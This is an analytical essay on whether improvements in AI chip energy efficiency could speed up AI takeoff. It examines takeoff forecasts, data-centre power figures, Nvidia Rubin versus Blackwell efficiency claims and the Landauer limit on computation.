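# How much hardware energy efficiency gains could speed up AI takeoff

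## What takeoff is and why energy might limit it

Artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at important work to far beyond it. The faster the takeoff, the shorter that period. AI runs on computer chips, and a data centre's power supply limits how many chips a developer can switch on. A chip's energy efficiency is the amount of arithmetic it does with a given amount of electricity. If chips were ten or a thousand times more efficient, the same data centre could train larger models and run more of them, and AI might improve faster as a result.

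### Operations, joules and watts

Most of the arithmetic inside an AI model is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Energy is measured in joules, and lifting an apple by a metre takes about one. A watt is one joule per second. A chip that draws 1,000 watts and performs 10^15 operations per second therefore gets 10^12 operations from each joule, written as 10^12 FLOP/J.

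Any such figure depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits reduces the energy per operation and allows more operations per second. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the rule of thumb that a chip's peak speed is usually inversely proportional to the number of bits, so the same chip performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Leading developers now widely use 8-bit numbers to train and run models. Epoch AI therefore measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, based on the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The H100 is an accelerator, a chip built for AI arithmetic, as are Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium.

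Developers use accelerators to train models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, using a vast body of data, until the model performs well. Running the finished model, called inference, produces the replies that users see. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent leading training run at about 10^26 operations and a typical reply at about 10^14, so one training run takes about as much arithmetic as a trillion replies. Companies use many times as much computation on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training and the other half for serving users, and more efficient hardware helps with both.

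### What counts as takeoff

Forecasters define the start and end of takeoff differently. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would profit from the switch and could make it within a year. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses a later period, from human-level AI to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures from an "automated coder", which could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project, to an AI that outclasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

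Much of the apparent disagreement about speed comes from using different markers. In Davidson's simulations, the median time to go from 20% to 100% was about three years, but one run in ten took under ten months and one in ten took over twelve years. Davidson guessed that the stretch Bostrom had in mind would take less than a year. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI Futures Model, gave a 30% chance that going from automated coder to superintelligence takes less than a year, and a 60% chance that it takes less than three.

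All of these measure capability, and effects on the world can lag well behind. In Davidson's growth model, for example, even unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold while physical capital and technology stay fixed. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* therefore separates capability from impact, and gives Paul Christiano's test as a measure of impact. Under that test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Chips affect capability first, so capability is the sense of takeoff that matters most for a question about hardware.

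Speed matters because a fast takeoff leaves little time to notice evidence of danger, or to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe to work with. It also gives rivals less time to catch up with the leader, which concentrates power.

### When, how fast and how far

Better hardware could change when takeoff starts, how fast it proceeds, or the level at which it stops. People often conflate these, but a single improvement does not necessarily affect all three.

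The start date depends on how quickly developers accumulate computation. Davidson's model originally gave a median date of 2043 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Computing and algorithms then improved faster than the model assumed, and according to the AI Futures Project, the same model with updated inputs gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. An efficiency gain that spread through the world's data centres before takeoff would also bring the start date forward.

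Hardware efficiency gains completed before takeoff begins add nothing to growth during takeoff, so hardware has to improve during takeoff to shorten it directly. Davidson points out that if the computation needed for AGI is held fixed, a faster takeoff implies a later AGI, because the weaker systems before it do less to speed up research.

The level at which AI stops improving depends on how much improvement is possible before some limit intervenes. Some of the AI Futures Project's simulations went from full automation of AI research to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration faded, and reaching superintelligence required more computing power. In that second case, hardware with more room to improve would raise the level AI eventually reaches, even if the improvement took decades.

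### Effective compute

Forecasters need a common currency for better chips and better programs, and most use effective compute: the amount of computation that older algorithms would have needed for the same result. In Davidson's illustration, one operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. The effective compute in the largest training run is then a product:

effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

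Because the terms multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% to 100% automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, or four orders of magnitude, though anything from one to eight seemed plausible. If human effort alone raises effective compute by half an order of magnitude a year, this takes eight years. In the full model, AI does a growing share of the research as it improves, and Davidson's best-guess inputs give about five years.

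Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides the sources of effective compute into better software, better chips and more chips. Training a new model takes about three months, putting a new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. Energy efficiency falls under better chips, so gains in it take longer to arrive than software gains.

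Davidson's product is measured in dollars and doesn't include energy. A new chip that costs half as much per operation but uses just as much electricity counts as a full doubling, even though it would add nothing for a developer who has spare money but can't get more power. Forethought's account includes energy in its long-run limits. Chip technology stops improving near the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit of information must release, and chip production stops growing when industry has captured all the energy available to it on Earth or from the sun. Multiplying these two limits gives energy times operations per joule, so efficiency is one of only two physical quantities that matter over the very long run. Whether it matters much in the next few years is a separate question.

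### Power times efficiency

The link between electricity and computation is one line of arithmetic:

operations per second = power in watts × operations per joule

Suppose a site delivers 100 megawatts to chips that achieve 10^12 FLOP/J. It performs 10^20 operations per second and finishes a training run of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. With chips ten times as efficient the run takes 28 hours, or else the developer keeps the twelve days and trains with ten times the computation. (Real runs take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.)

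The same arithmetic determines how many AIs can work at once. Davidson says AI can automate a task only if it can perform the task and there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it now. The number of copies a site can run is its operations per second divided by the operations per second that one copy needs. If the site's power is fixed, doubling its hardware's energy efficiency doubles the number of copies it can run.

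Available power is usually fixed, at least for a while. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that developers are turning to on-site gas generators because grid connections are slow, but many of these gas projects are still at an early stage. Ostrovsky cites one exception, a 140-megawatt data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI brought online in 122 days using gas turbines.

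Two large American data centers show how much efficiency can affect the computation available from a given amount of power. Epoch AI estimates that in late November 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site had 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment and computing capacity equivalent to 818,000 H100s. It estimates that Oracle's Abilene site, which serves OpenAI, had 824 megawatts but capacity equivalent to 1,019,000 H100s. Abilene gets over 50% more 8-bit computation from each megawatt, mainly because it uses Nvidia chips, while New Carlisle uses Amazon's own Trainium chips.

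Growth in computing capacity over time has depended more on power than on efficiency. OpenAI's disclosures show its power rising from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these disclosures into computing capacity, which rose about seventeenfold. Power grew by a factor of nine or ten, so efficiency contributed a factor of a little under two. The starting figure is heavily rounded, so the split is rough, but most of OpenAI's growth clearly came from running more chips.

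A site's efficiency also depends on how much of its electricity reaches the accelerators, which is about 40% according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The rest goes to cooling, networking, other server parts and power losses. Eliminating this overhead would multiply the computation by 2.5 at most, so a gain of several orders of magnitude would have to come from the chips.

### The present scale

At the end of 2025, the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI estimated this by adding up the rated power of all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold and multiplying by 2.5 for overhead. Actual consumption is lower, because the estimate assumes that every chip runs at full power at once. Epoch AI's best guess is that the chips then in operation were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together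 probably used fewer than 4 million of these H100-equivalents, so a single developer could grow for some time by taking a larger share of existing chips, even if the world total stalled.

Later estimates are higher and agree less closely. The market researcher TrendForce expects all data centres to reach 161 gigawatts in 2026, with AI servers making up 33.4%, according to a September 2026 report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That puts AI servers at about 54 gigawatts. Epoch AI's satellite-based survey had found 20.4 gigawatts at 99 sites by late November. Two months earlier, when the survey covered 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that it covered 44% of the world's AI computing. If the tracked sites' share of power is similar, the world total is probably above 40 gigawatts.

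Consumption figures look much smaller. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, forecasts that data centres will use 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026 and that AI servers will account for 31% of it, an average draw of 20 gigawatts. Most of the gap between 20 and 54 gigawatts is probably because the two firms count different things. Large AI sites typically draw 60–80% of their capacity, and a yearly average is lower than a year-end total when the total is growing fast.

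### Four premises

The argument that more efficient hardware could speed up takeoff is a chain of four premises:

1. Large gains in operations per joule are physically possible.
2. Those gains could arrive quickly.
3. Energy is, or will be, the binding limit on computation, the one that holds it back when other resources are available.
4. More computation speeds up AI progress.

Efficiency gains can fail to speed up takeoff for several reasons. If large gains took several decades to arrive, they would raise the level AI can eventually reach but do little to the pace of a takeoff lasting three years. If chips or money are scarcer than electricity, efficient hardware mostly lowers the power bill. If AI research is short of good ideas, extra computation allows more experiments, but nobody knows how to use them well.

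The sources disagree about whether energy is the binding limit. Gartner says power availability now constrains AI capacity. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports the IEA's finding that electricity supply is barely keeping up, with 93 large AI sites projected to need about 50 gigawatts in total. Ostrovsky expects supply to follow demand in the United States because energy costs little compared with the chips it powers, and a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power too. The following sections test the four premises in turn.

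## Ways to measure energy efficiency

Efficiency claims about the same machine can differ by a factor of ten or more. At peak, Nvidia's Rubin chips perform about 1.8 times as many 4-bit operations per joule as the previous Blackwell generation. Nvidia also reports that a Rubin system does up to 30 times as much work per megawatt. These figures measure different things, and only some kinds of gain would let a developer train a larger model or run more AIs on the same power supply.

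### Four measures

The narrowest measure is the energy a circuit uses for one multiplication or addition. Engineers give it in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule, and one picojoule per operation equals 10^12 FLOP/J. This leaves out the energy needed to fetch the numbers and the instruction, which can be far larger. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), by Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally, gives an example using energies for an old manufacturing process. One 16-bit multiply-and-add, which counts as two operations, takes 1.5 picojoules, while fetching and decoding the instruction and collecting its inputs takes 30. The efficiency is 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP/J for the arithmetic alone but 6 × 10^10 for the whole step, about a twentieth as much.

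Small prototypes look especially good on this measure. Nvidia researchers built a test chip of 0.153 square millimetres that reached 9.6 × 10^13 operations per joule, about six times the peak of a Rubin chip. It reached this figure at its lowest voltage, using 4-bit numbers, half of which were zeros. A circuit that small doesn't have to power the large memory and fast network links that a data-centre chip needs.

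Peak FLOP/J is a whole chip's top speed divided by its rated power. Long-run comparisons usually use this measure because manufacturers publish both numbers for most chips. It assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy all the time, which rarely happens. It also depends on the chip's power setting. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes two default settings for Rubin, 1,800 and 2,300 watts. The higher setting raises a rack's power draw by 20% but raises its speed by much less, so efficiency is lower at that setting.

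Throughput per megawatt is the number of tokens (pieces of text) a system produces each second for each megawatt it draws. A megawatt is a million joules per second, so a system that produces 100,000 tokens per second per megawatt uses ten joules per token. This measure accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data, and it can include the power used for networking and cooling.

A system's throughput per megawatt depends heavily on how fast it serves each user. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, which uses energy. Batching requests lets many users share each read, but serving each user faster requires smaller batches, so the reads use more energy per token. A fair comparison therefore needs a curve showing throughput per megawatt at every speed, since a manufacturer can choose which point on the curve to advertise.

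Useful work per joule is the number of tasks a system finishes per joule of energy. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, or 2,200 joules, to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* cites company figures of 0.24 watt-hours for a median Gemini query and 0.34 for an average ChatGPT query. For AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, the AgentPerf benchmark measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt. Nvidia reports that its GB300, a late Blackwell system, serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older Hopper generation.

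Useful work per unit of energy is the measure most relevant to takeoff, because AI research advances through finished experiments and working code. Gains in this measure are also the hardest to attribute to hardware, because a better model may finish the same task in fewer tokens, or a smaller model may do it with fewer operations per token. Dally estimates that software efficiency improved more than a thousandfold between 2012 and 2024, about as much as the chips did.

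The measures fit together roughly as follows:

tasks per joule = peak FLOP/J × share of power reaching the chips × share of peak speed achieved ÷ operations per task

A typical reply takes about 10^14 operations. At 2,200 joules per reply, that is 4.6 × 10^10 operations per joule, or about 3% of the H100's 16-bit peak. The chips receive only about 40% of a site's power, which explains a factor of 2.5 in the gap. The remaining factor of about 12 comes from idle arithmetic units and from the development energy included in Ostrovsky's estimate. These are round numbers for a typical case, but they show that a system's efficiency in use can improve greatly without any change in its peak FLOP/J.

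### The long trend

For decades, the peak efficiency of computers improved at a steady rate, a pattern called Koomey's law after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. *Efficiency's brief reprieve* (Koomey, 2015) puts the doubling time at about 1.5 years for the half-century before 2000 and 2.7 years after that. The earlier rate multiplies efficiency by 100 in a decade, and the later one by only 13. Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* (2016) gives nearly the same doubling times, 1.6 and 2.6 years, and attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling around 2000. Until then, smaller transistors had also run at lower voltages, so each shrink sharply reduced the energy used per switch.

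Koomey also tracked "typical-use" efficiency, which kept improving quickly after 2000 because manufacturers cut the power that idle machines draw. That matters for laptops, which are idle or asleep most of the time. AI accelerators are too expensive to leave idle for long, so peak efficiency is the better measure for them.

AI chips have improved somewhat faster than Koomey's later rate. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs doubled about every two years, or rose by a factor of 29 per decade. At 16-bit precision, the most efficient chips were Meta's MTIA, with up to 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/J, and the H100, with 1.4 × 10^12. As of late 2026, Epoch AI still gives a rate of roughly 40% a year. If that rate continued through a three-year takeoff (Davidson's median), efficiency would rise by a factor of 2.7.

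Nvidia's own figures are much higher. According to Dally, its chips became 1,250 times as efficient between 2012 and 2024, a gain of about 81% a year. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims a millionfold increase in throughput per megawatt over six generations, which is a broader measure. Dally's figure, like Epoch AI's, is for single chips, and most of the difference between those two comes from the number of bits used to represent each number.

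### Where the gains came from

Dally divides a 5,000-fold increase in the speed of a single Nvidia chip over those 12 years into five factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 32 | 32-bit numbers gave way to 4-bit numbers |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | One instruction now covers a small matrix multiplication |
| Manufacturing process | 3 | From the 28-nanometre process to the 4-nanometre one |
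| Sparsity | 2 | The chip skips some multiplications by zero |
| Die size | 2 | One GPU now contains two full-sized pieces of silicon |

Dally explains why number formats contributed most in his lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). Multiplying two numbers means combining every bit of one with every bit of the other, as in long multiplication, so the energy grows with the square of the number of bits. Halving the bits cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter.

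Complex instructions improved energy efficiency by spreading each instruction's 30 picojoules of overhead over more arithmetic. In 2017 Nvidia introduced an instruction that performs 128 operations using 110 picojoules. Each operation uses about 1.1 picojoules including overhead, compared with nearly 16 for the single multiply-and-add. Overhead has fallen to about 11% in current chips.

Between the 28-nanometre and 4-nanometre manufacturing processes, the spacing of the metal wires shrank by a little less than a factor of three, and performance per watt rose about threefold as a result. The process names differ by a factor of seven, so they overstate the improvement.

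Only part of the 5,000-fold gain in speed came from better efficiency. If speed rose 5,000-fold and efficiency 1,250-fold, the chips must now draw about four times as much power. Doubling the silicon raises speed and power in proportion, so it doesn't improve operations per joule. The factor of two for sparsity is mostly theoretical. According to Chu and colleagues, programmers largely ignored the feature because it forces half of the values to zero in a fixed pattern, which makes the model less accurate.

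The 32-fold gain from number formats is real, but it changes what counts as an operation. A 4-bit multiplication does less than a 32-bit one, and developers can only use it where the rounding doesn't harm the model's performance too much. Without the gain from number formats, the 1,250-fold improvement over 12 years falls to 39-fold, or about 36% a year, which is close to Epoch AI's 40%. Nvidia's trend is therefore faster mostly because of smaller number formats. Dally told a workshop of the US National Academies that the gains from number formats and complex instructions are now largely "mined out", according to its proceedings, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025).

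Dally's table describes the peak speed of single chips, so it doesn't include memory, networking or software. These affect throughput per megawatt, and they matter a great deal in the comparison between Rubin and Blackwell.

### Vera Rubin against Blackwell

Nvidia sells both the Blackwell and Rubin generations as racks of 72 GPUs. The Blackwell racks come in two versions, the original GB200 and the improved GB300. The Rubin rack is called Vera Rubin NVL72.

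Chu and colleagues report that a Rubin chip performs 3.5 times as many 4-bit and 8-bit operations per second as a GB200 chip. It has 1.4 times as many processing cores, arithmetic units twice as wide and a clock 25% faster. It draws up to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 watts for Blackwell chips such as the GB200. If a GB200 draws 1,200 watts, Rubin uses 1.9 times as much power, and its peak FLOP/J is 1.8 times as high. Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits, because Nvidia widened the arithmetic units only for lower-precision numbers, so at full power it performs fewer 16-bit operations per joule than the GB200.

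In July 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave published the first measurements from a Rubin rack. The rack produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack when both ran the model DeepSeek R1 at the same speed per user. Both systems used 4-bit numbers and the main software optimisations.

SemiAnalysis took the comparison apart the next day. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, kept CoreWeave's Rubin data but set it against their own July 2026 measurements of Blackwell. CoreWeave's GB200 figures dated from 2025, when the software for that system was still immature. With up-to-date software, the gains are smaller at most speeds:

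| Measure | Rubin's gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/J, 16-bit | about 0.8x | GB200 |
| Peak FLOP/J, 4-bit or 8-bit | about 1.8x | GB200 |
| Tokens per megawatt, up to 100 tokens per second per user | about 2x | GB300, 2026 software |
| Tokens per megawatt, near 200 tokens per second per user | about 4x | GB300, 2026 software |
| Tokens per megawatt, 300 tokens per second per user | 5.4x | GB300, 2026 software |
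| Tokens per megawatt, 150 tokens per second per user | about 10x | GB200, 2025 software |
| Tokens per megawatt, coding agents, 160 tokens per second per user | up to 30x | GB300 |

The tenfold gain is for about 150 tokens per second per user, where Rubin's lead over an up-to-date GB300 is between twofold and fourfold. The old baseline therefore accounts for a factor of 2.5 to 5, partly because the GB300 has better hardware and partly because of a year of software improvements. CoreWeave's choice is defensible, since Rubin's software was also new and will probably improve, as Blackwell's did. But a buyer in 2026 would be choosing between Rubin and the Blackwell systems of 2026.

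The 5.4x figure is also misleading because it compares the systems at 300 tokens per second per user, where the GB300 is at the very end of its range and can serve hardly anyone. Almost any working system would beat it by a wide margin at that speed. At 350, the ratio is infinite, because neither Blackwell system can serve the model at all, while Rubin still produces 70,703 tokens per second per megawatt, or one token for every 14 joules.

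The test probably understates Rubin's advantage in some ways. DeepSeek R1 is an old and fairly small model by current standards, and each test was a single exchange with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Rubin's main strength is its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can read data from memory), which is about 2.8 times Blackwell's and should help more with larger models and longer conversations. CoreWeave also ran the test on a pre-production rack.

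In August, Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reported results for a workload of that kind. The test used AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded AI coding agent sessions, in which the input can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens. With the newer model DeepSeek V4 Pro, Rubin delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300. According to Nvidia's technical account, that result is for a speed of 160 tokens per second per user, and SemiAnalysis's review is pending.

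The 30-fold gain holds only for that workload at that speed. ServeTheHome (2026), reporting from the Hot Chips conference, says Nvidia's slide showed gains rising from 10x to as much as 30x as the speed per user increased. We would expect this pattern if the GB300 were again approaching the end of its range. The gain also depends heavily on the choice of model. On the same benchmark, Nvidia found that the GB300 beat the older H200 by up to 15 times with DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times with the larger Kimi K3.

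Rubin's gain in CoreWeave's test had different sources from those in Dally's table. None of it came from smaller number formats, because both systems already used 4-bit numbers. Circuit design and a newer 3-nanometre process raised peak FLOP/J, but only by about 1.4x over the GB300, assuming the GB300 draws 1,400 watts. The GB300 itself performs 50% more 4-bit operations per second than the GB200. Rubin's 2x lead at ordinary speeds must therefore come partly from faster memory and from network links with twice the bandwidth. These matter more at higher speeds, where small batches make memory the bottleneck.

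The relevant gain is probably close to 2x for a developer who wants to run as many AIs as possible on a fixed power supply, and larger for one who wants each AI to think quickly. The cost saving is smaller than the energy saving, because a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour to own and operate, compared with $1.84 for a GB200. Ibarra and colleagues find that, at ordinary speeds, Rubin's tokens are only about 1.5 times cheaper than the GB200's.

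### What a partial improvement is worth

New hardware often improves one part of a system by a large factor and leaves the rest alone. Suppose a task takes one unit of energy, and one component uses a share f of it. If engineers make that component g times more efficient, it uses f/g, while the rest of the system still uses 1 − f. The efficiency of the whole then improves by:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/g)

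If a component uses a fraction f of a system's energy and becomes g times as efficient, the whole system becomes 1/(1 − f + f/g) times as efficient. If f is 0.2 and g is 1,000, the result is 1/0.8002, or 1.25, so the system becomes only 25% more efficient. Even if the component used no energy, the gain could never exceed 1/(1 − f). A tenfold gain for the whole system therefore requires improving parts that use at least 90% of its energy, and a thousandfold gain requires improving parts that use at least 99.9%. Computer designers apply the same formula to running time and call it Amdahl's law.

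In Epoch AI's breakdown of a data centre's power use, for every watt that the GPUs draw at peak operation, the rest of the server draws 0.53 watts, and network switches and management machines draw about 0.21. Cooling, lighting and power losses add another 0.70. This comes to 2.44 watts, so the GPUs account for about 41% of the total.

If the GPUs used no energy and everything else stayed the same, the site would get 1.7 times as much computation from each megawatt. The actual gain would be larger, because GPUs that use less energy also need less cooling. If cooling and power losses shrink in proportion, the limit is 2.3 times, and GPUs that were ten times as efficient would achieve 2.1 times. Better GPUs alone can therefore only slightly more than double the computation a site gets from each megawatt. Gains of several orders of magnitude also require other processors, memory and networks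 that use far less energy for the same work.

These shares vary from site to site. Epoch AI's figures come mainly from specifications for GB200 systems, and it assumes that cooling, lighting and power losses add 40% to the power the computing equipment uses. Nvidia puts this overhead at 25% for Blackwell sites and 10% for Vera Rubin sites, which use warmer cooling water and so need less refrigeration. With 10% overhead, the GPUs' share would rise to 52%, within the 50% to 60% that Ritchie gives for the largest data centres.

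The same limit applies inside the GPU, where arithmetic is only one use of energy. Vivienne Sze of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the National Academies workshop that moving data uses much more energy than computing with it. Dally said there that most of the energy goes to computation, but he was comparing it with communication between GPUs, while Sze meant data movement in general.

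Suppose arithmetic uses half of a GPU's energy, which is a high estimate if Sze is right. It would then use about a fifth of the site's energy. A new device that cut the energy used for arithmetic by a factor of a thousand would raise the site's output by a factor of 1.25, or about 1.4 if cooling used less energy as well.

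## The least energy a computation can use

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, and ordinary chips erase information at nearly every step. This minimum, the Landauer limit, allows about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per joule at room temperature. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts this limit into a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, about three million times what chips achieve today. Chips that work the way present ones do can't get near that ceiling, because they can improve by a few thousand times at most. Chips that avoid erasing information could exceed it and have no fixed ceiling of their own, but so far they exist only as small prototypes.

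### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived the limit in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961). He pictured a bit as a particle in one of two valleys with a hill between them. The left valley represents 0 and the right valley represents 1. Erasing the bit means making the particle end up in the right valley, wherever it started.

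This would take no net energy if the starting position were known. A particle on the right can stay there, and one on the left can be pushed over the hill, with a braking force on the way down recovering all the energy of the push. But these are two different procedures, and a computer applies the same one to every bit regardless of its value. No single frictionless push can do both, because the laws of motion also work in reverse, and the reversed push would have to send a particle from one starting point to two different places, which is impossible. Some energy must therefore escape to the surroundings.

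The amount follows from counting states. Before the erasure the particle can be in either valley, and afterwards it can be in only one, so the number of possible states has halved. Entropy measures that number on a logarithmic scale, and halving it lowers the entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin). Total entropy can't fall, according to the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the bit loses. At temperature T they do so by absorbing heat:

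least heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Wiping memory is only one way to erase information. Landauer called a step logically irreversible if its output doesn't determine its inputs. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. If the inputs are random, two bits of information go in and 0.81 bits come out. The gate loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 0.82 kT of heat.

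Bennett (2003), in *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, argues that a machine can't avoid the minimum energy for erasing a bit by using a separate routine for each value of the bit. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton had proposed such a device, in which neither routine would dissipate energy. Bennett's reason is that both routines have to lead back to the same next instruction. Two possible histories merge into one at that point, which is itself an erasure and dissipates kT ln 2 of energy.

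### Experiments

Half a century after Landauer's paper, Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues reported the first direct test in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012). They used a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre wide, floating in water. A laser beam switching rapidly between two points created the two valleys. To erase the bit, they lowered the hill, tilted the landscape so that the bead moved to the chosen side, and raised the hill again. They calculated the heat from film of the bead's motion and averaged it over more than 600 cycles. As they stretched the cycles to tens of seconds, the average heat fell to kT ln 2 but not below it.

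A later experiment, reported in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (Barros, Whitelam and colleagues, 2026), came closer to the limit and worked much faster. It used a tiny beam that vibrates about 1,090 times a second. The energy used in a slow erasure, lasting about a fifth of a second, matched the limit to within a 1% uncertainty. Theory and experiment therefore both strongly support the limit, but it is much less certain how many erasures useful arithmetic requires.

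### From erasures to operations

Forethought reasons that an 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. Dividing 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule by ten gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. Forethought takes 10^13 FLOP/J as today's figure, so efficiency could improve by about 6.5 orders of magnitude, and it uses this number in estimating how far AI-driven chip research could go. A leading training run of 10^26 operations would use about one kilowatt-hour at the limit, compared with 2.8 million kilowatt-hours at 10^13 FLOP/J.

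The starting figure is roughly right for the peak efficiency of the newest chips. Rubin reaches about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/J with 8-bit numbers. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) lists a speed and power for the H100 that work out to 5.7 × 10^12 FLOP/J, but that speed assumes the chip can skip half of the multiplications. Without this assumption, the figure is 2.8 × 10^12. Correcting the starting point therefore adds at most half an order of magnitude. Efficiency in actual use is far lower than these peak figures.

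The count of ten erasures is much less reliable, because an ordinary multiplier erases closer to 200 bits. A textbook circuit for multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers contains 64 AND gates and 56 small adders with two outputs each. Together they produce 176 intermediate bits, and the next multiplication overwrites all of them. An 8-bit floating-point number has fewer digits to multiply, but it also has an exponent to add, and chips usually accumulate the results in a wider format.

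Ten bits per operation is a guess about how engineers will build the circuits, and in principle the number could be far lower. An AI chip mostly multiplies long lists of numbers in pairs and adds up the products, so thousands of operations produce a single result. The model's weights stay in memory afterwards, so the multiplication doesn't have to destroy them. If a circuit could also clear its intermediate results by reversing the steps that produced them, instead of erasing them, it would need to erase only a small fraction of a bit per operation.

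### The price of reliability

Heat causes random fluctuations throughout a circuit, and a bit needs enough energy that they rarely flip it. The chance that thermal noise flips a signal of energy E is roughly e^(−E/kT). At kT ln 2, that chance is one half, so the bit is useless. At 30 kT, it is about one in 10^13. For a training run of 10^26 operations with ten bits each, keeping the expected number of errors to one would take 62 kT per bit.

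AI models can tolerate occasional errors, so 30 kT may be enough. Frank and Edwards (Sandia National Laboratories and the University of Texas at Dallas) also treat roughly 30 kT per transistor channel as the level where thermal noise starts to matter. A range of 30 to 62 kT is 43 to 90 times the Landauer limit.

A strong signal doesn't have to be an expensive one, because a circuit can in principle get the energy back. In the experiment by Barros and colleagues, the hill between the two states was 12.5 kT high, yet a slow erasure cost only 0.69 kT. Ordinary chips instead turn the whole signal energy into heat each time a bit switches. For them, the cost of reliability applies in full:

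| Assumptions | Ceiling, FLOP/J | Gain over Rubin's 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures per operation, kT ln 2 each | 3 × 10^19 | about 4,000,000x |
| 200 erasures per operation, kT ln 2 each | 2 × 10^18 | about 200,000x |
| 200 erasures per operation, 30 kT each | 4 × 10^16 | about 5,000x |
| 200 erasures per operation, 62 kT each | 2 × 10^16 | about 2,400x |

About three of Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude therefore depend on circuits that recover their signal energy and don't erase their intermediate results. Only nearly reversible hardware could approach Forethought's ceiling, although Forethought presents it as the limit for ordinary, irreversible computing. Even the lower rows are optimistic, because they leave out the energy used by wires and memory. That energy sets a lower ceiling on the efficiency of CMOS, the transistor technology used in nearly all current chips.

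### The price of speed

Erasing a bit quickly costs more than erasing it slowly. Where friction with the surroundings dominates, the least average energy for an erasure that takes a time τ is:

energy = kT (ln 2 + B/τ)

B is a constant of the device, comparable to the time the particle would take to drift from one state to the other. Barros and colleagues found that the same formula fits slow erasures of their vibrating beam, with B equal to 4.2 swings. An erasure that takes six swings, or about 5.5 milliseconds, therefore uses twice the Landauer limit.

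The formula fails for erasures so fast that the beam can't pass its heat to the air in time. The beam's effective temperature then doubles, which raises the minimum from 0.69 kT to 1 kT, and repeated erasures add to the heating. *Reliability and operation cost of underdamped memories during cyclic erasures* (2023) found that above a certain speed the temperature rises sharply and the memory stops working reliably. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network to shape the push, and for erasures lasting a single swing, its method used a quarter of the energy of their simple procedure.

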